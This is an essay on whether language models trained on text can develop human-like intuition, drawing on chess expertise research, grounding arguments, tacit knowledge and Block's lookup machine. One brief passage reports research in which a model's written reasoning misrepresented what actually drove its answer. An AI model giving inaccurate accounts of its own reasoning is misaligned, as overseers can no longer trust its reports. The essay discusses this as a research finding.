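# Can a language model trained on text acquire human-like intuition? What its outputs and its inner workings show

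## What intuition is and what it would mean for a model to have it

Psychologists who study expertise use "intuition" to mean a fast judgement, made without deliberate steps, whose grounds the judge cannot fully state. A chess master relies on it almost entirely when playing many weaker opponents at once. The master moves quickly, hardly looks ahead, and reacts to weaknesses in each opponent's position as they appear. In a tournament, the same master calculates a good deal. The psychologist Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), thought that a master's rapid play was weaker than tournament play, but by surprisingly little.

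Large language models are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further afterwards. They give quick answers to questions that people settle by intuition, such as whether a sentence sounds right or which of two moves looks better. Some researchers argue that no model can acquire intuition from text, because text leaves out what intuition develops from. Others reply that a model may reach the same judgements through a different internal process. Part of the disagreement is about what "intuition" covers, and psychology offers a fairly definite answer to that question.

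### Intuition as recognition

Simon argued that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He imagined a cook who can promptly tell her friends how long a dish should stay in the oven, but says she has no systematic rules and just goes by experience. Simon thought her explanation was correct. The situation supplies a cue, and the cue gives her access to the answer in memory. Similarly, people recognise a friend without knowing which features they go by, and they could not describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. The account needs no special faculty, and Simon did not confine it to people. He thought a computer program could recognise in the same sense, using a large set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that", which work together like an indexed encyclopedia.

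Much of the evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched. They did differ in their memory for positions. After looking at a board for about five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They took middle-game positions from published games, at about White's 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces still on the board. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then set up as much of it as he could on an empty board. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On boards with the pieces scattered at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three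 players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. A master who just had a better memory would have kept his lead, so his advantage had to come from knowing how pieces tend to stand in actual games.

To find out what form that knowledge takes, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between placing one piece and the next. In a companion task, the original position stayed in view and the players could glance back at it. Pieces that a player put down after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart, so Chase and Simon treated a longer gap as the boundary between two "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that players remember as one unit. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three stereotyped kinds: chains of pawns,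 the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

When the experimenters tried nine new positions from master games, the master recognised four of the games within a second, yet he recalled those four boards hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%). He drew on a stock of recurring configurations, and having seen the particular game before added almost nothing. The same distinction matters for a language model, which may do well on a question because the question was in its training text or because it has learned patterns that also fit questions that were not in that text.

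The 1973 study tested only three players, and each saw only two random middle-game boards in the memory task. Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment in *Expert Chess Memory* and again found the two-second boundary, but their masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master. They also extended the theory to include large "templates" in long-term memory. Sala and Gobet (2016) reported that experts keep some reliable advantage even on random material, which the 1973 study did not detect. The main idea still holds, because the gap between strong and weak players is far wider on boards that resemble real chess.

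### When an intuition deserves trust

Recognition can go wrong, and psychologists long disagreed about how often it does. Gary Klein had spent his career studying the successes of experts such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they disagreed on rather little. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Simon's definition and derive two conditions from it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback.

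Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Psychologists call this tacit knowledge. When interviewers took them through particular cases, the nurses described a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so traders have nothing stable to learn, however long they work. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches kept coming true because he did not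 wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

"Intuition" is also a name for an experience, the sense of conviction that comes with an answer. People can feel this conviction even when the answer is wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but the feeling did not fade. A wrong intuition comes to mind in the same way as a right one, and the experience gives no sign that it is wrong. For example, when people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four and are asked to guess her university grades, most immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. They have used a heuristic, a rule that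 works in many cases but does not follow from the structure that generates those cases.

So a feeling of certainty is a poor indicator of skilled intuition. The dispute over language models is mainly about whether their judgement is reliable, and researchers can study that without deciding whether a model feels anything.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts out as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. During the first stage of training, called pre-training, software feeds it text in pieces about the length of a word or part of a word. At each point the network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The software then adjusts the weights so that the piece that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts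 about the world. If the network learns any, it is because they help it predict the next piece.

The network passes its input through a stack of layers to produce a forecast. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and each layer recalculates that list, also using the lists for earlier pieces. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so researchers who want to know how a model handled a particular question usually look at the activations.

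In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on example answers, on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for solving tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists all three kinds of post-training data for that November 2025 model. OpenAI describes grading the work of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) during reinforcement learning.

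Most leading models of 2026 are not text-only either. A text-only model has had no images, sound or physical interaction in training. Developers want systems that can read a chart or listen to speech, so they include such material in the training data. Gemini 3 Pro's pre-training data included images, audio and video along with text and code. GPT-6 Astra learned from more than a billion images and more than a million hours of audio, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. A model's output can be a misleading guide to whether the model is text-only. Claude Fable 5.1 outputs only text, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes, but Anthropic also tests it on multimodal tasks, which go beyond text, and on operating a computer.

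If a current model judges colours much as people do, we can't tell whether text alone was enough, because the model has also learned from pictures. We can find out only by testing a text-only model, and such models are often older or smaller than the ones people now use.

Rewards also bear on Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because they give a model a different kind of feedback from pre-training. Pre-training feedback is immediate and unambiguous, but it concerns what a writer wrote next. A model trained on a nurse's notes learns how the notes continue, and it learns whether the infant was ill only as far as the notes record it. A reward for a program that runs, or for a proof that passes a checker, is feedback on the task itself. The resulting judgements should therefore be more trustworthy in fields where such checks exist.

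### Outputs, representations and mechanism

The description of intuition as "fast, without deliberate steps" fits a model that answers straight away. It fits less well when the model first writes out a long chain of reasoning, as many current models do. The written reasoning also may not accurately show why the model gave its answer. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the written reasoning misrepresented what drove a model's response, or in which the answer could already be read from the model's activations before the reasoning began. Psychologists do not expect people to explain their own decisions accurately either.

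If a model is quick and accurate at something people do by intuition, someone who calls this "human-like intuition" may be making any of three claims, and the debate often fails to distinguish them. Comparing numbers is a simple example. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the two are close, so they are slower to compare 8 and 9 than 2 and 9.

- The claim may be about outputs: the model's answers show the same pattern, with more errors or less certainty on close pairs.
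- It may be about representations. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the network can use. Here the claim would be that the model places 8 nearer to 9 than to 2, as though along a line.
- Or it may be about mechanism, the sequence of internal steps by which a network gets from input to output. The model would have to answer by comparing positions on that line, and not, for instance, by consulting a store of memorised pairs.

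Evidence for the first claim does not establish the third. Kahneman and Klein recount an old example from clinical psychology. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, which predicted them from a weighted sum of the 11 test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. The formulas predicted the clinicians' judgements, but that does not show that the clinicians were adding up weighted scores in their heads.

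Shah and colleagues describe this in terms from the vision scientist David Marr. Two systems can agree at the computational level, meaning that they solve the same problem, but differ at the algorithmic level, meaning that they use different representations and steps. Shah and colleagues add that even outputs are hard to compare, because a model has no reaction time in the human sense and researchers have to choose a substitute. One common choice is surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to a piece of text in its context. Researchers who use it assume that people read surprising words more slowly. Another is the distance between two items in the model's internal space, which researchers have used for the number comparisons above. A match that looks strong on one measure may weaken or disappear on another, and larger models do not always predict human reading times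 better.

Researchers use three main methods to test claims about the inside of a model. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property, such as the size of a number, from the network's activations. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems, such as a model and a group of people, treat the same pairs of items as similar or different. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations during processing, made to test whether the output changes as expected.

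Probes and similarity measures give evidence about representations. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, and two systems can arrange the same items similarly while doing different things with them. Interventions give the most direct evidence about the mechanism because they test whether a pattern affects the answer. Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the model, so to call its mechanism human-like, a researcher also needs an account of the human mechanism. For most intuitions, that account is still much rougher than the one Chase and Simon gave for chess.

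## What text leaves out, and what can be recovered from it

Simon argues that an intuition starts from a cue, and that experts learn their cues by looking at boards, handling infants or opening ovens. A text-only model is trained only on the cues that somebody wrote down. Several researchers and philosophers conclude that its judgement must remain worse than a person's, though they disagree about why. Some point to information about the physical world that is never written down, or to the missing connection between words and things. Others argue that experts cannot put their skill into words, or that a system trained to predict human text can do no better than the humans who wrote it.

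All of these arguments concern text alone, so they apply only partly to the leading models of 2026.

### Missing information

Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made a well-known version of the argument in *AI and the limits of language* (August 2022). Browning was then working on the philosophy of AI at New York University, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. They start from the fact that every representation keeps some information and drops the rest. Language is good for describing separate objects, their properties and their relations, but bad for describing irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the brushwork of a painting or the movements that keep a surfer upright. People can still understand each other because they share an understanding of the world that they did not get from language. For example, readers of "the box was in the pen" can tell that "pen" means a playpen because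 they know roughly how big boxes and pens are.

Browning and LeCun infer that a model learns only what fits through this narrow channel, and that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence." They grant that a network trained to predict the answers to puzzles must acquire some skill at solving word problems or explaining jokes, because a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones. But they compare the result to a student who has picked up a subject's jargon without understanding the subject. They put a model's memory at about a paragraph, which is out of date now that models can take in whole books, but their argument about the channel doesn't depend on that figure.

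In *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides from Harvard, LeCun (2024) also compared how much data a child receives through vision with how much text is used to train a large language model. He assumed that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and that two million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes a second, which gives 20 megabytes a second and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes in total. He put the training text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth as much.

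The rate per fibre was probably too high. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite an estimate of roughly 10⁷ bits a second for one human retina, which physiologists scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Two eyes would then send about 2.5 megabytes a second. With a round figure of 2 megabytes, the sum becomes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

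LeCun now uses a similar total. At the RAISE Summit in Paris, he put all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual intake at about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

So the child takes in roughly as much data as the corpus contains, and the argument has to rest on the kind of data. LeCun answers that video is repetitive but dense with information about how the world works. He may be right, but sight can't be essential, because a child born blind receives almost none of these bytes and still grows up with common sense, and even with a fair knowledge of how colours relate. Unlike a text-only model, however, blind children touch things, move about and drop their toys.

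By 2026 LeCun was putting much of his emphasis on action. In an April lecture he called language-based systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants systems with a world model, an internal representation they can use to predict the state of the world after an action they are considering. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes eight-month-old infants in high chairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch it fall. The infants are running an experiment, which a system that only reads text cannot do. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) makes the general point that systems which learn purely from observation have trouble telling causes from correlations.

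Some of LeCun's other objections have more to do with deliberation than with intuition. In his 2024 slides, he argues that if each piece of an answer has a chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 pieces would be right 37% of the time, but a one-word verdict 99% of the time. He also objects that a pure language model does not search for a solution, but a chess master playing many opponents at once hardly searches either. LeCun describes game-playing programs as combining a network that scores the possible moves with a search that follows up the best ones, and intuition in Simon's sense looks much more like the scoring.

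The best reply to the argument from missing information is that the people who wrote the text lived in the world, and their writing carries traces of it. Nobody needs to have stated that a dropped glass survives more often on carpet than on stone. The pattern will show across thousands of remarks about kitchens, parties and broken glasses, even though each remark contains very little information. Laboratory reports, recipes and repair forums also record many experiments, in which someone changed one thing and wrote down what happened. A model that reads them gets the results of experiments it did not choose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes language modelling, world modelling and choosing actions as variants of one task, predicting something from its context. Records of actions and their outcomes could therefore teach all three. The same work cautions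 that a system may predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned the effects of actions.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally the problem of recovering the state of the world from text. People in a world with state *s* produce a text *x* with probability *P*(*x* | *s*), and the learner must infer *s* from *x*. Different states can produce much the same text, so the text does not determine which state produced it, and more text may not help. The learner also needs a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to assume one kind of pattern over another when it generalises.

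This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. If people would write the same things in either of two states of the world, including in answer to any question, then a model that confuses the two states will never give a wrong written answer because of it. The ambiguity can cause errors when people would answer differently but nobody has written about the case, such as whether a particular pile of boxes is about to topple.

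Alaswad and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the text left nothing out. They invented a game, FLUX, defined entirely by rules in ordinary language, then turned the rules into a simulator and trained reinforcement-learning agents in it. These agents won about 79% of their games, while leading language models playing from the text won 11%. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state of play. The comparison is uneven because the agents had practised and the language models had not. Long games also test planning more than quick judgement. Still, the language models played badly despite having rules complete enough to build the whole game from. Showing that a fact can be recovered from what people write therefore doesn't show that training recovers it.

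### Form without meaning

Even if text carried every fact about the world, a model might still fail to connect words with the things, sensations or actions they stand for. Philosophers call this connection grounding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to sensory experience and building the others from those. A child who can already pick out horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from the description "striped horse". A text-only model has the description but lacks the basic set of symbols tied to the senses.

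Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define "form" as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intention usually involves something outside language. They argue that a model can't learn this relation from training text, because the text contains the forms but not the intentions.

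Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns of the conversation well enough to cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

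This has not held up well as a forecast about models. The octopus had read one conversation, while a language model has read a large part of the web, including many discussions of bears and sticks, and current models give passable advice on fending off a bear. Bender and Koller can answer that this does not show the model understood its advice. But then their objection is no longer about the quality of the model's judgements, which is most of what matters when asking whether it has intuition.

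Merrill and colleagues give a more exact version, which Xie and Alanwar summarise. If expressions are transparent enough, meaning that what they stand for does not change with context, a system can learn enough from the assertions in a text to imitate the expressions' meanings. When an expression can stand for different things in different contexts, as "here" and "she" do, the task can become uncomputable. This rules out a general guarantee of success, but it does not show that a model will fail on the sentences people actually write.

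Ellie Pavlick thinks it is too early to use the lack of grounding as an objection, in *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023). Whether a network lacks grounding depends on what its representations are like, and researchers have to find that out by examining them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière go further in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five meanings of grounding and argue that only one, reference, matters for whether a model's states are about the world. In the philosophical theories they use, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Post-training can supply the function. When raters reward true answers about Paris, training preserves internal states because they track the facts about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pre-training may do the same in limited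 domains. They conclude that a model can refer without a body or senses, and that having both would not be enough.

The theories behind this are contested, but even if they are right, being able to refer to something is very different from having intuition about it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses the word "elm" to refer to elms, because other people can tell them apart. Conversely, a system might sort trees well from written descriptions while philosophers still dispute whether it means anything by "elm".

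Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn which entries are alike and how they combine, perhaps just from statistics about which words occur together. A person who has seen a beech knows the content of its entry, such as what the tree looks like, but a model without sensors can only infer that content from neighbouring entries. On this view, a model trained on text should be better at judging how things compare than at judging what they look or feel like.

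### Skill that experts cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar observation to criticise the AI of his day, which worked by explicit rules. He thought that beginners follow rules but experts respond directly to the situation, using a familiarity that comes from having a body and dealing with the world. Simon disagreed because he expected that a large enough set of rules would recognise situations as an expert does.

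The engineers who built expert systems in the 1980s interviewed specialists and wrote down their answers as if-then rules. The systems worked in some narrow fields but disappointed elsewhere. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, takes this as evidence that discrete rules cannot capture what makes someone an expert.

Applied to language models, the argument is that experts can't put their skill into words, and text consists of what people have put into words, so the skill isn't in the text and a model can't learn it from text.

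Text contains both people's descriptions of their skills and what those skills produced, such as chess moves, edited sentences, diagnoses, verdicts and successful jokes. Few English speakers could state the rule that puts size before colour, but they write "big red balloon" and almost never "red big balloon", and a learner can pick up the order from the examples. Goldberg's formulas did something similar on a small scale, without anyone asking the clinicians how they had decided.

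Cheng's paper therefore supports the defenders of language models more than the critics. In his view, the models succeeded because nobody tried to make the knowledge explicit. Training stored it implicitly in the weights, much as an apprentice picks up a skill through practice.

His stronger claim, that such knowledge cannot even in principle be written as rules, is harder to accept. He argues that if human-readable rules could describe everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, and expert systems have proved weaker than language models. But those systems contained only the rules people managed to write, and nobody has compared a language model with the best rules that could exist.

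Cheng also uses the story of Cook Ding, from the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, to argue that there could be no such rules. The cook carves an ox perfectly, and each element of the cut, such as the angle of the wrist or the force, depends on all the others. Cheng thinks that discrete rules cannot express this mutual dependence. Yet physicists write equations for quantities that depend on one another, and a language model is a finite list of numbers and instructions on a digital computer. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Cheng criticises, seems closer to the truth when he says that the physics of cycling can be written out but no rider could compute with it in time. The weaker claim that no one can write the rules in a form a person could use is enough to explain why the expert systems disappointed.

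A learner can infer a skill from examples only if they record both the situation and the response. Chess notation gives the whole position as well as the move. The same is more or less true of a proof, a program or a paragraph that an editor has improved. A nurse's notes may record that she called the doctor but leave out the change in the infant's colour that made her do it. Cook Ding's skill with a knife left no text at all, and Cheng agrees that it is a problem more for robots than for language. So the reply is strong for crafts that work with symbols, and it weakens as more of the cues go unrecorded.

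Examples may also teach something other than the skill. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its answers on ordinary pictures fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears, but they also fit one about slitted and round pupils, so they do not show which rule, if either, it uses. She takes her definition of "tacit knowledge" from the philosopher Martin Davies: the system must represent a rule implicitly, and that rule must cause its behaviour. Davies denied that neural networks could have such knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. Her evidence concerns facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, so it does not show that models have an expert's feel for a position.

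### The limit of imitation

The remaining argument would hold even if text left nothing out. Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so a model with a perfect score would copy the writers exactly and be no better than they are. Dupoux and colleagues list a version of this argument among the common worries about language models, namely that such a model cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment.

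The argument does not apply to training that rewards a model for solving tasks, since a model that learns from whether its program runs is no longer copying anyone. There are three replies to the argument as it applies to pre-training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, each line of a list might give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict them. Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to manage this with large primes. His point was that the prediction task does not limit a model's ability to the author's level.

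The nurse's notes work the same way. She enters the blood test result after the laboratory reports it, but the model has to predict that line from the earlier ones. Training penalises it for each infection it fails to predict, including those the nurse missed. An ideal predictor would therefore predict infections better than she did wherever her notes contained signs she had overlooked.

Real training may come nowhere near that, because the penalty is small. Suppose a model improves from an even guess about the test result to 90% confidence in the right one. Its surprisal falls by about 0.85 bits. Spread over a 500-word note, that is less than two thousandths of a bit per word, while a good model's surprisal on ordinary prose is a few bits per word. Learning the medicine does improve the score, but nearly all the rest of the score depends on spelling, grammar and the habits of people who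 write notes.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed more broadly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model has to understand the reality that gave rise to a text to predict its next piece well. In another conversation that year, he gave the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the clues. LeCun accepts something close to this principle. He told Manyika that the idea of learning by prediction was that a system would come to understand the structure of its data, though he had hoped to see this with video and was surprised at how well it worked for text.

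Sutskever's claim depends heavily on how well the model predicts. A reader who has noticed that the first suspect in detective novels is seldom guilty will beat chance without following a single clue. Budding describes an image model that learned to label pictures "horse" from a watermark, because all the horse pictures in its training set had one. The model scored well, and researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined what it was using. Sutskever's claim is plausible for a perfect predictor, which would have learned every regularity in the text. An actual model falls well short of that, and it may have reached its score through heuristics.

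The third reply relies on errors cancelling out. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

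A language model can work like a vote of this kind even if nobody designed it to. If 60% of the people who write about a question get it right, a model that predicts them accurately will give the right answer a probability of about 0.6. A user who samples answers according to the model's probabilities will get a wrong one about 40% of the time, as often as the writers are wrong, while one who always takes the most probable answer will get the majority's view, which is correct here. The same model can therefore perform like an average writer or better, depending on how people use it, and some models have played better chess than the players they learned from.

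The advantage of a majority vote depends on judges being right more often than not and erring independently. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one judge. If all three learned from the same mistaken textbook, the vote adds nothing. Many errors of intuition are shared in this way. Most people guess too high a grade for Julie, the early reader, and a model that settled on the most common answer would too.

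## Whether the same outputs need the same inner workings

A model might make the same quick judgements as people but reach them by a different process. Some would say that such a model has intuition, and others that it only imitates intuition. Philosophers had this argument long before language models existed, usually about intelligence in general.

### Behaviour and causal roles

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing thought a debate about the ordinary meaning of "think" would end in something like an opinion poll. He was willing to treat passing as sufficient for intelligence, but he did not claim that every intelligent being would pass.

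One weakness of this test is that a judge may credit a simple program with intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody," it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and fail an intelligent machine because its style is odd.

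Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that leads to distress and attempts to get away. Hilary Putnam's 1967 version, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computer. A table lists, for each state and input, what the computer outputs and which state it enters next. The table doesn't specify what the computer is made of, so a silicon chip could in principle be in the same states as a brain. On this view, a model could have intuition in Simon's sense if it had states that played the role of recognition, letting a cue call up what the model has learned.

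This is a stricter requirement than Turing's, because two systems can give the same replies while quite different things happen between question and answer.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that behaviour is not enough for intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first removes the judge from the Turing test and supposes that "intelligence" simply means the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

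The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and carries on like this for the hour. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

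He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone watching only one board would credit Jones with superb intuition.

Block accepts that an intelligent system may work differently from people. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films unintelligent just because their minds processed information quite differently from ours. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligence. Block had doubts about functionalism and hoped his argument would help its critics, but a functionalist can agree that his machine isn't intelligent, since nothing in it plays the role of a belief or a wish.

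The obvious objection is that the list would be too large to build. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and he is right about definitions. But researchers who use behaviour as evidence about real machines can disregard a machine that could never exist.

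The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could keep up. He assumed that speech carries about 5 bits a word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. There are then about 2^(16.7*t*) possible conversations of *t* seconds, and a store of *N* bits cannot cover them all once *t* exceeds

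*t* = log₂ *N* / 16.7.

If the store filled the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, *N* would be about 5 × 10¹⁸³ and *t* about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add 0.6 seconds. Including the time signals need to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. By the same formula, a terabyte, roughly the size of a very large language model, would cover conversations of eight or nine words.

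So a model that talks sensibly for an hour is not looking up whole conversations. It must compute its replies from something far more compact, but we can't tell from this what it computes. Block thought that a fairly small store of conversations, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. He also imagined a computer that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. This method doesn't need a bigger machine for a longer conversation, and Block still thought the machine would not be intelligent. That conclusion is much less convincing for the simulation than for the list of conversations, because such a detailed simulation would contain states corresponding to the person's own.

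The argument from size is also weaker for intuition than for conversation, because many quick judgements answer a short question with a single word. For example, 14 colours form only 91 pairs, and a model could easily have stored how alike people find each pair. When a test has few items and they appear in the training text, the model could plausibly be looking up its answers.

Simon's account of intuition also includes a kind of lookup, since the expert's answer comes from memory. But Chase and Simon's chess master stored smaller units than Block's machine did. He remembered small groups of pieces, which recur in games he had never seen. A machine that stored only whole positions would have no answer once a game reached a position that was not on its list. Stored material in a model therefore does not count against its having intuition, provided the material is general enough to apply to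 new cases.

### Task, procedure and hardware

David Marr's levels of analysis help to separate these possibilities. He distinguished the task (the computational level), the procedure (the algorithmic level) and the hardware (the implementational level). One of his examples was a cash register. Its task is arithmetic, so the total should be the same whatever order the items go through in. The register could work in decimal or binary, which is a matter of procedure, and it could have gears or a chip inside, which is a matter of hardware. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives bird flight as another example. The same aerodynamics apply to every bird, but some species mostly flap and others soar.

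In Turing's game, systems are compared by how they perform a task. Functionalists compare the procedures that systems use and accept any hardware that can carry them out. Block's machine performs the same conversational task as a person but uses a very different procedure.

When researchers compare people with machines, they can easily slip from claims about outputs to claims about inner workings. Some had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks depend on feedback, meaning signals sent from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback might not be necessary for these tasks. Even if a mechanism is sufficient for a task and people use it, other mechanisms may also work.

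A match in procedure will not satisfy everyone either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, divides Marr's hardware level into three levels, one of which is the coupling between an organism and its environment. Someone who agrees with Dreyfus that expertise depends on having a body would say a text-only model lacks something at this level, however closely its procedure resembled an expert's.

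### Competence and performance

Two systems can also use similar procedures and still produce different outputs. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge that explains a capacity, from performance, what a system does when it has to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction.

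He takes his examples from research on children and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But they may just have poor control of their hands, so psychologists devised a test in which babies only had to look. In puppet shows, an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and the babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

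A fairer test confirmed the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

Machines and people work under different constraints. A vision system may receive an image that is equally sharp everywhere, while human vision is sharp only at the centre. The system also often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person could say anything. Firestone recommends giving both the same constraints where possible, or else adapting the task to each. For instance, a fairer test at the invented game FLUX would let the language models practise first. If they still made illegal moves, it would be more likely that they had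 not understood the rules.

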